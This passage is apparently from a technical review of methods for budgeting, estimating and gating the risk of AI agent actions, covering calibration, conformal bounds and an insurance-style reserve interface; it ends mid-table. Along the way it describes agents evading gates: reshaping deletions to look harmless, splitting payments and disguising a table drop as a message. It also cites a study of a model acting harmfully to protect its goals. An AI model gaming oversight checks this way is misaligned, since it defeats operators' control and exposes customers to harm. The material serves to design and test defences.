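Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, also put the running total in the state, but for an agent that operates indefinitely. Their penalty grows with the accumulated overspending until it reaches a fixed rate per unit. They prove that, with high probability, the total overspending after T steps grows no faster than about √T. A run 100 times longer may therefore overspend by about ten times as much in total, but a tenth as much per step. The proof requires a limited number of states and known harms. The guarantee also lets earlier underspending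 offset later overspending, so it suits a limit on long-run average pollution better than a limit on fatal accidents.

Training alone still often fails to keep agents within budget. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), three methods trained simulated racing agents with a cost budget of 25. All three stayed within budget on the easiest level, but on the next level every run went over, and the methods' average costs ranged from 45 to 133. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) found only one method whose average final cost was within budget on every task, while two competitors went over on more than half of the tasks. The methods that went over failed to meet a limit on average cost, which is easier to meet than a limit on every run. These failures are a good reason to keep a gate outside the agent even when the agent has learned to budget.

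Some researchers have applied the idea to language models. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) adapts Sauté's balance to guide a model's output without retraining. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) writes the initial and remaining budget into the text that an agent reads and penalises overspending during training. However, that budget covers the cost of the agent's actions, not the harm they may do.

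### Saving, rushing and overspending

An agent that tracks its remaining budget may skip a useful action so that it can take a better one later. Suppose the shop's agent has $100 left on Saturday, enough for one deletion. A deletion now would save three hours of work, but there is a 50% chance that one available on Sunday would save ten. Waiting would save five hours on average, so an agent that plans well will wait.

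If the better deletion hasn't turned up by late Sunday, the agent gains by making any deletion that saves even a minute, because the remaining $100 expires at midnight. Any agent that maximises reward within a window and gets nothing for unspent budget has the same incentive. The shop could discourage this by requiring each action to bring a minimum benefit, or by giving the agent some credit for unspent budget.

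The experiments support part of this picture. On the double pendulum task, Sauté agents spent about 38 of their 40 units on average. When Sootla and colleagues hid the balance, the agents spent much less and did worse at the task, apparently because they were hedging against a limit they couldn't see. So the agents used the balance to spend more of their allowance. But the totals don't show when in a run they spent it, and they had no calendar budget about to reset. A rush before the deadline is still only a prediction, and a more speculative one for language models, which may not maximise reward as consistently.

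The gate's own rule can also allow the car to use most of its risk budget in the last step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, limits each step to the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left, and tightens the limit further in heavy traffic. With 10 units for ten steps, the car may use at most 1 in the first step. If it uses nothing for nine steps, it may use almost 10 in the last. Adding a fixed maximum per step to the changing limit would prevent this. In simulated driving, the system reduced the collision rate to 0.7%, compared with 8.2% for a car with no safety filter. A filter with a fixed limit might have done as well, so the result doesn't establish that tracking the budget helped.

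Sauté has a different problem. Once the remaining budget falls below zero, it applies the same penalty at every step, whatever the agent does. An agent that has exceeded the budget by 1 therefore has no incentive to avoid exceeding it by 1,000, unless the run ends as soon as the budget is exceeded. Yu and colleagues' penalty avoids this because each further unit of cost lowers the reward.

Planning also makes errors in the risk estimates more harmful. Suppose ten routes each carry a true risk of 0.5%, but some are overestimated and others underestimated. A planner looking for the safest route will choose the one with the lowest estimate, say 0.2%, and deduct less than half the true risk from its budget.

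## How the risk of a single action is estimated and calibrated

Planning can magnify errors in the risk estimates, so their source matters. The shop charges $100 for deleting a customer record because a deletion has a 0.05% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, and both numbers must be estimated. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a record that looks like a duplicate. A language model could score the deletion against a checklist, a predictor trained on past agent runs could estimate how close it is to causing harm, or an engineer could estimate the probability of each thing that has to go wrong for it to cause a loss.

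### A score built from a checklist

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, rate an action on a list of *dimensions*, such as privacy, consent and reversibility. A language model can propose dimensions and score each one from 0 to 1, and a person can correct the result. The *gamma score* is a weighted sum:

γ = u₁S₁ + u₂S₂ + … + uₙSₙ,

where uᵢ is the weight of dimension i and Sᵢ is its score, averaged over the contexts that matter for it. Dividing γ by the sum of the weights and multiplying by 100 gives a figure between 0 and 100. With the sample thresholds in the paper, the agent may go ahead below 30, needs a safeguard between 30 and 60, and has to ask a person above 60.

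Suppose the deletion scores 0.1 for privacy, 0.2 for consent and 0.9 for difficulty of reversal, weighted equally. The overall score is 40, so the agent needs a safeguard, such as a confirmation. If the shop adds fairness at 0 and transparency at 0.1, the score falls to 26 and the agent can delete the record without asking, although the deletion is just as hard to undo. AURA also measures how unevenly the scores are spread. Here that measure would be 65 out of 100, which should lead someone to check the outlier.

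Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate the scheme with a web agent about to submit personal data to an untrusted site. The action scores 58, so the agent stops to confirm the user's email address and identity. They don't test whether higher-scoring actions cause more harm.

The gamma score is therefore at best a ranking. An action that scores 60 is not necessarily twice as likely to cause harm as one that scores 30, nor is the harm necessarily twice as large, so adding up the scores in a ledger would be meaningless. The shop would first have to find out how often actions at each score go wrong and how much harm they cause.

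### A predictor trained on past runs

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on recorded agent runs in which the first harmful step is known. Before each action, the network summarises the run so far and predicts how that summary would change if the action went ahead. It uses this prediction to produce a hazard score for harm from the action itself and a build-up score for harm that may follow in the next few steps. A high hazard score blocks the action, and a high combination of the two scores, with the build-up score smoothed over recent steps, puts it on hold.

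Both scores lie between 0 and 1, but the build-up score reflects how close a step is to harm, not how likely harm is. In training, its target is 1 for the step just before the harmful one, 0.51 for two steps before and 0.26 for three steps before. All of these steps come from runs that reached a harmful step, so a target of 0.26 doesn't mean a 26% chance of harm.

The researchers trained the system on SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which risk builds up gradually. On SafetyDrift runs held out from training, it flagged 96.3% of the unsafe ones and 3.7% of the safe ones. All the detection and false-alarm rates reported for that test are multiples of 1/27, so 3.7% is probably one false alarm. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, a test built around malicious instructions, it flagged 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

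Lin and colleagues also attached it to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The safety rate on 48 unsafe cases rose from 18.75% without a guard to 72.9%, while the success rate on 52 harmless tasks fell from 94.2% to 90.4%.

To turn such results into a charge, the shop also needs to know how common unsafe runs are. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, a guard with the AgentDojo rates would flag about 294 safe runs in every 1,000 runs and catch the unsafe one 77% of the time. A flagged run would then have a 0.26% chance of being unsafe, and an unflagged run about 0.03%. In a test set where half the runs are unsafe, a flagged run would have a 72% chance of being unsafe.

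### Failure, harm and severity

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average loss, given harm.

The middle factor depends on how much the system does without human review. For the shop's deletion, suppose the agent picks the wrong record 0.5% of the time, and in 10% of those cases nobody can restore it from a backup. With a loss of $200,000, the expected loss is 0.005 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $100. If the nightly backup stops working, the middle factor rises to 1 and the expected loss rises to $1,000, which would use the whole weekly budget. An estimate based only on how often the agent picks the wrong record would stay the same.

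This output is a loss in dollars, so a ledger can add it up. Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender whose system fails on 3% of credit applications, with an average loss of $50,000 when harm follows. The expected loss per decision is $1,275 if 85% of failures get through, and $225 if human reviewers reduce that share to 15%. Srivastava and Sah use these figures only as an illustration, and they leave testing to future work.

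Srivastava and Sah show that the middle factor equals the chance that a faulty decision is carried out, provided that every faulty decision carried out causes harm. This makes the factor easier to measure, because developers can test how often reviewers or automatic checks catch a fault. But the shop can often restore a wrongly deleted record, so this shortcut would set its middle factor at 1 instead of 0.1. The formula also assumes that harm comes only from failures and that automation doesn't affect how often they occur, though Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that highly automated systems may receive different amounts of testing.

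Even with the right formula, the inputs can be guesses. For the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012, Srivastava and Sah assume a possible loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure causes harm. From these figures and the actual loss, they infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But one loss isn't enough to estimate how often similar deployments fail. The calculation treats the actual loss as the average over all deployments, including those that went well.

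### Predicted and observed harm

An estimator is *calibrated* if harm follows as often, and costs as much, as it predicts. To check the frequency, the shop groups past actions by their estimated risk and counts how many went wrong. For example, the record might look like this:

| Estimated chance of harm | Actions | Predicted harms | Observed harms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 104 | 1.04% |
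| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 31 | 0.31% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The 1% estimates are about right. The 0.1% estimates are too low by a factor of about three, so the shop should triple the corresponding charges to the risk budget. An estimator can need this correction even if it ranks all the actions correctly by risk.

The observed rate of zero in the bottom row is only weak evidence that the 0.01% estimate is too cautious. A true rate of 0.03% would still produce no harm in 10,000 actions about 5% of the time, so the shop can't rule out a charge that is nearly three times too low.

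If each action has a chance p of causing harm and the actions are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a record without harm has to be long enough that it would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate really were 1 in 10,000:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

If one of the actions causes harm, the requirement rises to about 47,000 actions. Supporting the estimated risk of 1 in 2,000 for the shop's deletions would take about 6,000 harm-free deletions, or 23 years at five a week. With only 600 harm-free deletions on record, the shop could not support a rate below 0.5%. If it used that figure as a conservative bound, each deletion would count as $1,000 and use up the week's budget.

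Simulated trials are faster, but repeated trials of the same scenario aren't independent. If the shop runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, it gets 30,000 results, but a scenario the agent handles safely will probably come out well all 100 times.

Estimating the probability of each step that leads to a harm can take fewer trials than estimating the harm directly, because each step is much more common. The shop can estimate the rate of wrong deletions from a few thousand test cases and separately check how often restoring from backup fails. It can multiply the two rates only if the second is the rate of backup failure after a wrong deletion. If a server fault both causes wrong deletions and corrupts backups, multiplying the overall rates would underestimate the risk.

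### Language models as judges of risk

Schemes such as AURA get their scores from a language model. Lin and colleagues compared their system with several that use language models to judge actions. These included Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier; GuardAgent, which checks actions against safety requirements; AgentDoG-1.5, a model trained to judge agent behaviour; and SafePred, which uses a language model to predict an action's consequences.

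| System | SafetyDrift: unsafe runs flagged | SafetyDrift: safe runs flagged | AgentDojo: unsafe runs flagged | AgentDojo: safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.7% | 77.8% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| GuardAgent | 88.9% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 30.6% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 55.6% | 59.3% | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| SafePred | 37.0% | 44.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |

On SafetyDrift, three of the four systems flagged a larger share of the safe runs than of the unsafe ones. They did better on AgentDojo, where the danger is more likely to be visible in a single step. The SafetyDrift sample is small, and the researchers were comparing the four systems with their own, which they had developed on SafetyDrift data. Newer language models may do better.

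The table shows whether the systems could detect unsafe runs, which is easier than estimating a probability. It doesn't show whether actions that a language model rates at 0.1% risk go wrong one time in a thousand. Satta Chiris and Mishra also conclude from earlier research that language models alone can't reliably evaluate risk in most contexts. Among other problems, a model may answer differently when someone rewords the question.

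A language model may be more useful for estimating its own failure rate. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports tests of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, in 252 situations where its assigned goal conflicted with avoiding harm. When researchers made the model choose between a harmful answer and a refusal, the probability it assigned to the harmful answer almost exactly matched how often it then took the harmful action. Developers could use this probability to estimate a failure rate without sampling thousands of actions, but only for harms they have anticipated and written out as a choice. It wouldn't help with the duplicate record, because the agent mistakes the wrong record for the right one.

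### A bound from past errors

If the shop can't trust an estimate, it can add a safety margin based on how wrong similar estimates have been. *Split conformal prediction* is a standard way to choose the margin. For example, the shop's agent might also order stock, and the shop might want a bound on the next order's loss that holds 95% of the time.

1. Set aside 99 past orders with known losses, none of them used to build the estimator.
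2. For each order, subtract the predicted loss from the actual loss.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error in position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.
5. Add it to the predicted loss for the new order.

If the 95th error is $25 and the estimator predicts a loss of $40, the bound is $65. The method works even if the estimator is poor, though the bound is then high. The method assumes the new order and the 99 old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning any sequence of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it exceeds the 95th of the old errors at most 5% of the time.

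For the record deletion, the same procedure would give a bound of $0, which is correct because a deletion loses more than $0 only 0.05% of the time, far less often than the permitted 5%. To cover a harm this rare, the shop would need a permitted chance below 0.05% and at least 2,000 past deletions. The margin would then be the largest error among them, and if none had gone wrong, the bound would still be $0. So a conformal bound can be useful for common losses of varying size, but it doesn't remove the need for data on rare ones.

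The 5% is also an average over all the sets of past orders that the shop might have collected. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) points out that with 500 past cases and a target of 10%, there is a 48% chance that the true miss rate exceeds the target. The standard rule sets the bound so that 9.8% of the 500 cases exceed it. For 90% confidence that the true rate stays below 10%, a formula the paper quotes from earlier work allows only about 6.4% to exceed it. The paper's own formula allows about 5.4%, but its guarantee still holds as the shop adds cases and recalculates the bound.

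The guarantee also depends on which cases go into the calibration. Lin and colleagues used the conformal method to set DreamGuard's thresholds from safe runs only. This limits how often the system interrupts harmless work, but not how many harmful runs get through.

### When the agent or its environment changes

Exchangeability fails if the new cases differ systematically from the old ones, as they did when DreamGuard's false alarms rose on AgentDojo. This could also happen to the shop if it moved to a new database or started selling to businesses. A reserve built from conformal bounds, or a limit based on the costs of past tasks, would then be unreliable.

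The gate can also change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the gate blocks the deletion of records with open orders, and the agent learns to close the orders first. The new deletions then look like the harmless ones in the old data, although they aren't harmless. An agent may change its behaviour even without further training. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) told an agent that a gate would check its actions, and 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort, more than predicted from runs without the announcement.

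Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate whole runs instead of single actions. Steps within a run may affect each other in any way, as long as complete runs are exchangeable. Their system scores each step for problems such as an irrelevant document or a failed tool, and combines the scores into one for the run. It accepts the run if this score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise retries, stops or asks a person. Auditors or automatic checks determine which past runs really failed. The system then picks the highest threshold for which

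(1 + number of accepted failures) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of past runs and α is the target. With 99 runs and a target of 8%, the threshold may let through at most seven failures. A target of 0.01% would require at least 9,999 past runs, even if none had failed.

In the paper's most realistic test, an agent searched public text passages and used a counting tool. Midway through, the tasks became harder and the search less reliable. A rule that judged only the final answer then had a risk of 35.5%, against the target of 8%. The full system reduced this to 5.5%, but it intervened in 86.4% of the harder tasks. A stopped run counts as harmless under the paper's definition, so 5.5% is the share of all tasks that were accepted and failed. The system accepted only 13.6% of the tasks, so about 40% of those it accepted must have failed.

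Opoku and Banahene also give past runs more weight if they resemble current ones, and calculate an allowance for the remaining difference. In a separate test with changing conditions, the typical allowance was 0.675, more than eight times the target of 0.08. The observed risk was 0.003, but the system intervened in 97.7% of runs. They treat a large allowance as a sign that the old data no longer apply.

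### A running test of actual losses

Opoku and Banahene propose an alarm that tests whether losses have risen above the target, which doesn't require new runs to resemble old ones. It works like a series of bets that each run will fail. The bettor starts with $1 and stakes part of it on each run, at odds that would be fair if runs failed exactly as often as the target allows. If the balance grows a lot, the failure rate is probably higher than that. After t runs the balance is

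Mₜ = the product, over runs s = 1 to t, of exp(η(Rₛ − α) − ψ),

where Rₛ is the loss in run s, α is the target, η sets the size of the bet, and ψ is a correction that prevents the bettor from gaining on average while the target holds.

With a target failure rate of 8% and one reasonable choice of bet, each failure multiplies the balance by 2.59 and each success multiplies it by 0.86. At the target rate, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 2.59 + 0.92 × 0.86 ≈ 1. By Ville's inequality, a balance that starts at $1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The alarm therefore goes off at $20, or at 1/δ dollars for a false-alarm chance of δ. The operator can check the balance after every run without increasing that chance.

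If the failure rate rises to 25%, this bet takes about 24 runs to reach $20 at its typical rate of growth. At 16%, it takes about 110. The alarm is much slower for rare harm. If the target is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is twice that, even the best bet needs roughly 78,000 actions to reach $20.

The alarm can remain valid when the agent adapts, because it requires only that each run's expected loss, given everything that came before, stays within the target. But it needs actual losses, and a shop may not discover a wrongly deleted record for months. If the alarm uses the estimator's scores instead, an action whose risk was underestimated won't set it off. Opoku and Banahene prove the limit on false alarms but don't report how quickly the alarm detects excess losses in practice.

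### Reassessing a changed agent

Before using a stricter gate or a new model, an operator would like to know the new risk. AGENT-RISK replays each recorded run under the new rule until the first step where the new system would have acted differently. If there is no such step, the recorded outcome still applies. If the new rule would have stopped the run, the operator counts the harm recorded up to that point, having decided in advance how to value the stop. If the agent would have continued differently, the records alone usually can't determine the outcome.

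The records need to show when harm occurred. Suppose a new gate would have stopped a run at its third step. If the log records only that the run caused harm, nobody can tell whether the stop would have prevented it. In one test on 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues could certify that harm under a stricter gate was at most 6.4% with step-by-step records, and at most 15.9% without them.

If an agent can try again after a gate refuses an action, old logs don't show what it would have done next. Zhao and colleagues studied two gates with an agent that typed commands in a test environment. For the gate that intervened less often, they estimated from the old logs that between 24.4% and 34.5% of runs would involve harm. They then restored saved copies of the environment at the points where the gate would have refused an action, and let the agent continue. This gave an estimate of 27.9%, close to the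 28.8% they found when they ran the gate live. For the stricter gate, the estimate was 15.8% and the live result was 16.5%. With the old logs already available, this method needed about half as many agent calls as a live test designed to reach the same decisions.

Treating each refusal as the end of the run would have given an estimate of 24.5% for the gate that intervened less often, and it would have been approved under the 25% limit. The same error can occur with a risk budget. When a deletion is blocked, its estimated risk isn't counted against the budget, but the agent may then do something else that is harmful.

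Replacing the model can make the old logs almost useless. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs from 99 runs, it didn't reproduce any of the runs in full, while the original model reproduced them all. So the shop couldn't assume its old charges would apply to a new model. It would have to repeat its tests on the new model or use much higher charges until it had enough data.

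### How the gate selects underestimated actions

Even an estimator that is right on average can be wrong about the actions the gate admits. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 actions. Half have a 0.0001 chance of causing harm, and the other half have a 0.01 chance. The gate admits only actions rated 0.0001. The estimator rates all the safer actions correctly, but it also rates 25 of the 500 riskier ones at 0.0001.

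The gate therefore admits 525 actions, and the ledger records

525 × 0.0001 = 0.0525 expected harms.

The true figure is

500 × 0.0001 + 25 × 0.01 = 0.30.

The true risk is nearly six times the risk recorded in the ledger, and the 25 misrated actions account for five-sixths of the true risk. Across all 1,000 proposals, the estimator predicts 4.80 harms and the true figure is 5.05, an error of 5%. If it had also rated 25 safer actions as risky, its total would have been exactly right, but the ledger would still have understated the risk by about the same factor.

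The shop could find the problem by checking calibration among admitted actions only, but harm is so rare that this would be slow. With 0.30 expected harms per batch, about 74% of batches would cause none. Ten batches would cause three harms on average, compared with the ledger's estimate of about 0.5.

Having a person recheck a random sample of admitted actions would be faster. About 5% of admitted actions are misrated, so a reviewer who can recognise them would find around five in a sample of 100. The shop could then charge every admitted action 0.00057, the true average for that group, and the ledger would show 0.30.

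That correction holds only while the mix of proposed actions stays the same. If an attacker steered the agent so that all 525 admitted actions were misrated, the true expected number of harms would be 5.25, but a ledger using the corrected charge would still show 0.30.

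## An insurance-style reserve charged for each agent action

A well-estimated charge limits harm only if something deducts it from a budget and blocks any action the remaining budget can't cover. Chen, a researcher in risk management and insurance whose gate the shop's agent already uses, published two papers in May 2026 on how to do this. One gives the mathematics. The other, *Insuring Every Action*, describes and tests the *Actuarial Action Interface*, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. An insurer sets money aside for each risk it takes on and stops taking on more when its capital runs out. Chen applies the same practice to single actions.

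### The charge as a difference between two risks

Chen charges an agent only for the risk that the safe default would avoid:

charge = risk(loss if the agent acts) − risk(loss if it takes the safe default).

Suppose the shop's deletion has an expected loss of $100, and leaving the duplicate record in place has an expected loss of $20 because a customer might receive two parcels. If risk means expected loss, the charge is the difference, $80. When the difference is negative, the charge is zero, so an agent can't earn extra budget by doing something safe. Both losses include harm up to the end of the contract period, so the calculation also needs a fixed assumption about what the agent does for the rest of that period. The loss estimates can come from a simulator, a causal model or logs of past runs.

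Risk need not mean expected loss. Chen's reference measure, *entropic risk*, gives extra weight to large losses:

risk(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)],

where a larger γ gives them more weight. With γ at 1/100,000 per dollar, a 0.05% chance of losing $200,000 has a risk of $319 instead of $100, while a 1% chance of losing $50 stays at $0.50. If the deletion could lose $400,000, its risk would be about $2,645, more than eight times as high. At $319 each, and with no loss from the safe default, the shop's weekly $1,000 would cover three deletions instead of ten.

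Entropic risk is also *time-consistent*. If one plan's entropic risk tomorrow will be at least as high as another's, whatever happens in between, its entropic risk today is also at least as high. Some common measures of tail loss (the size of the rare, largest losses) lack this property. A gate that used them could rank plan A above plan B in the morning and reverse the ranking in the afternoon, regardless of what new information it had received.

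### Seven classes of action

To find the safe default, the interface sorts each action into one of seven classes.

| Class | Example | If the budget can't cover the action |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View an order | Runs free of charge |
| Additive write | Add a row, save a draft email | Runs free of charge |
| Low-value payment | Issue a small coupon | Runs free of charge |
| Modifying write | Update a row | Record the proposed change without applying it |
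| Destructive | Drop a database table | Log the proposed deletion |
| High-value payment | Issue a refund above a set cap | Draft the payment for approval |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Ask a person |

An action's class depends on what the action does, not on the tool's name. In one of Chen's tests, renaming a permanent account deletion as an "archive" operation left its charge unchanged. An action that fits several classes counts as an external commitment if it binds an outside party, since the operator can't undo that alone. The cap that separates low from high payments doesn't change with the size of the budget, because otherwise an operator with a large budget could avoid the charge on large refunds by relabelling them.

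Three of the classes carry no charge, so the budget doesn't limit them. An agent could issue a thousand mistaken $50 coupons and still have its whole allowance. Chen proposes a separate budget for reading private data and a cumulative charge on small payments.

### Quote, bind and commit

An action passes through three steps. At the *quote* step, the interface translates the agent's request into a standard form, finds its class and safe default, and calculates the charge as the estimated risk difference plus a margin for error. The balance doesn't change yet. At the *bind* step, the ledger deducts the charge if the balance covers it, and the interface issues a signed token for that action. If the balance is too low, the agent gets the safe default or a person takes over. At the *commit* step, the tool accepts the token and carries out the action. The agent never holds a password for the database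 or payment system, so it can't act without a token.

The ledger binds one request at a time and deducts the charge before the action runs. This prevents two agents from spending the same balance, as in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger.

A quote can also go out of date. For example, an agent might get a quote for dropping an unused table just before another program starts writing orders to it. The token therefore includes a fingerprint of the data the quote was based on. If the data have changed, the token is void and the agent needs a new quote.

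Chen records the difference between charges and actual losses so that a later system could adjust its prices, but the tested version doesn't use that record.

When the interface can't interpret a request, it lists up to five plausible readings and reserves the highest charge among them. Treating such failures as safe outcomes would make an unreliable model look cheap. Chen's June 2026 sequel, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, reports that the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid requests about 36% of the time in one test. It proposes a fee for each failure, so that operators don't gain by choosing a model whose requests never reach the gate.

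### The budget guarantee

The mathematical paper proves that if every charge is at least as large as the action's true risk difference, the true risk differences of all executed actions add up to no more than the budget, although actual losses can still exceed it.

*Insuring Every Action* contains a guarantee about actual losses, which needs a stronger condition. The charge cᵢ must cover the action's loss Lᵢ with high probability, given everything that has happened so far:

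P(Lᵢ ≤ cᵢ | history before action i) ≥ 1 − αᵢ.

Here αᵢ is the error allowed for action i, and the allowances for all actions add up to at most α. Chen's proof starts with the same union-bound argument as Wang's:

1. Call it a miss when an action's loss exceeds its charge. The chance of one or more misses is at most α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ α, even if the actions affect one another.
2. If there are no misses, each loss is at most its charge, so the total loss at any point is at most the total charged.
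3. The gate approves an action only when the balance covers its charge, so the charges never exceed the starting budget.

The losses stay within the budget with probability at least 1 − α. Step 3 holds only because the ledger deducts each charge before the action runs.

If α is 5%, the guarantee doesn't limit losses in 5% of cases. For example, if an agent makes 100 deletions, each with a 0.05% chance of losing $200,000, a charge of $0 per deletion would meet the condition because 99.95% of deletions lose nothing. Yet the chance of losing at least $200,000 across all 100 is almost 5%. The interface would charge more than $0 because it adds the estimated risk difference, but the guarantee would hold even if it didn't. An operator who worries about tail loss therefore has to limit it separately.

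Chen also doesn't claim that charging for risk improves results overall. An agent may respond by switching to a worse action elsewhere, or by doing nothing when no safer action would complete the task.

### Bounds that hold given the history

Like Wang's proof, this one requires each charge to hold given the history so far, which is much harder to achieve than a bound that holds on average. Suppose a charge covers the loss in 99.95% of the shop's past deletions. If the agent has just switched off the nightly backup, the same charge is too low for the next deletion.

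Selecting actions for their low quotes causes the same problem as it did with the shop's misrated actions. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) describes a similar problem in insurance pricing, where a program searches for customer profiles with low predicted claims. The profiles it finds may not resemble the data the insurer used for calibration.

Even without selection, the bounds need a lot of data. If the total error allowance is 5% and the agent takes 100 actions, an equal split gives each action 0.05%, so each bound must hold with 99.95% probability. For split conformal prediction, which sets a margin from past errors, *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the minimum number of calibration cases:

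n ≥ (1 − 0.0005) ÷ 0.0005 = 1,999.

With fewer cases, the only valid bound is one that excludes nothing. A run of 1,000 actions would need at least 19,999.

Even 1,999 cases may give too small a margin. If the cases are independent, a result in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.05%. The shop could cut that chance to 5% by using the largest error among about 6,000 cases as the margin.

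More calibration cases don't help if the agent's future actions differ from them. Chen acknowledges that split conformal prediction generally fails when the agent's choices depend on the charges, and points to adaptive methods instead. An operator could also pick mild calibration cases, a problem the June sequel leaves open. Chen suggests that the contract require a separate sample for auditing.

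### Splitting one refund into five

If the charge is proportional to the amount, splitting a refund doesn't change the total charge. But an operator may want the charge to rise faster than the amount, because large exposures can be disproportionately dangerous, and then splitting a refund lowers the total. Suppose the charge is the refund squared, then divided by 1,000. One $500 refund uses $250 of the budget, while five $100 refunds use $10 each, or $50 in total.

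Chen prevents this by charging for the increase in cumulative exposure:

charge = Φ(exposure after the action) − Φ(exposure before it),

where Φ(E) is the charge for a total exposure of E, here E²/1,000.

| Refund | Charge if priced separately | Cumulative exposure | Charge on cumulative exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 | $10 | $100 | $10 |
| Second $100 | $10 | $200 | $30 |
| Third $100 | $10 | $300 | $50 |
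| Fourth $100 | $10 | $400 | $70 |
| Fifth $100 | $10 | $500 | $90 |
| Total | $50 | | $250 |

The total now equals the charge for one $500 refund. Each action's "after" value is the next action's "before" value, so the intermediate terms cancel and only Φ(500) − Φ(0) remains. This result, the *no-splitting theorem*, holds for any Φ and any way of dividing the amount.

Actions with equal charges can still lead to different payouts. In one test, the gate blocked a $500 refund because it needed 675 units of budget and only 500 were available. When small payments were free, ten $50 coupons paid out the same $500 without any charge. Chen then set the cumulative charge at 1.5 times the amount by which the total exceeded $50, so ten coupons also needed 675 units. But an agent that issued them one at a time could still get seven through, paying out $350 for a charge of 450 units.

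Chen therefore has the gate set the charge for the whole bundle before the first coupon runs. This works if the gate can identify which coupons belong together. If the agent reveals them one by one, the gate can't set a charge for the bundle in advance, although the charges still stay within the budget.

The theorem also assumes that, within one ledger, risk depends on the total and not on how the agent reached it. A fraudster might learn from five small refunds which excuses the agent accepts. The next refund would then be riskier than the formula calculates from the total.

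### Separate sessions, entities and proxy agents

The no-splitting theorem applies within a single ledger. If an operator opens new sessions, routes payments through related companies or starts proxy agents, each session, company or agent may get its own ledger that starts at zero. In the June sequel's example, each ledger charges nothing for the first $100 and half of anything above it, so ten $100 refunds in ten ledgers incur no charge. If the contract combines the ledgers and charges half of the full $1,000, the total charge is $500 however the operator divides the refunds.

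The insurer can combine the ledgers only if it knows who controls each one. Chen's proof assumes that operators can't hide related companies or proxy agents, so someone still has to detect them. Related-party rules and audits would help, as they do in ordinary insurance.

An operator could also declare a reliable model and run a worse one. In another of the sequel's examples, this saves $200 in charges, and the insurer's checks detect the switch 30% of the time. The penalty must be at least $200 ÷ 0.3 = $667 to remove the gain. If the checks could never detect the switch, no penalty would be large enough.

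Agents can disguise actions in a similar way. In one of Chen's tests, a tool for sending raw database commands was given a command to delete a table. The gate classified the command as an ordinary external message, charged 230 instead of 1,000, and let it run. A stricter version of the gate reads the command before setting the charge and blocks it, but this version recognises only the command patterns in the test.

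### Four test environments

Chen measures the effect of a budget with the *Authority Frontier*, a curve showing the share of an agent's proposed actions that the gate allows at each budget. In most of the tests, actions count more toward this share if they belong to a more consequential class or involve a larger sum. The table gives the budgets needed to reach three points on the curve, in the paper's reserve units.

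| Environment | Data | Average charge for all proposals | Budget for 50% | Budget for 75% | Budget for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 520 | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retail | 30 recorded runs | 400 | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline | 30 recorded runs | 1,032 | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database | 360 replayed runs | 9,602 | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

The budget needed to release half of the authority is 22 times larger for the database than for refunds. The paper's text puts the database figure above 8,000, the largest budget tested, but it also reports a 55% release at 8,000, which fits a figure below 8,000. Chen attributes the differences between environments to how hard each one's worst actions are to reverse. Since the paper also sets the prices and some of the losses, these differences describe the four test set-ups, not whole industries.

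The refund simulator offers the most direct comparison between the budget and a per-action threshold. Chen counted wrongly refused requests as losses, so a gate couldn't do well by blocking everything. The average loss was $302 without a gate. With a fixed cap on each action, which released about 75% of the authority, it was $287. With the budget set at 700 units, which released 77%, it was $147. The improvement is large, but it comes from five invented scenarios.

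The retail and airline runs are recordings of OpenAI's older GPT-4o model in τ-bench, a public test of agents that serve customers. The test's maintainers now call these tasks superseded. The replays don't simulate what happened to the customers, and Chen estimates losses from the charges themselves. The replays can therefore show how much the gate would have released, but not whether actions with higher charges did more harm.

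### A budget large enough for one catastrophe

For the database tests, Chen recorded 360 runs without the gate, 30 for each combination of three models and four scenarios. The interface then replayed these runs at different budgets.

| Budget | Runs with a destructive action | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
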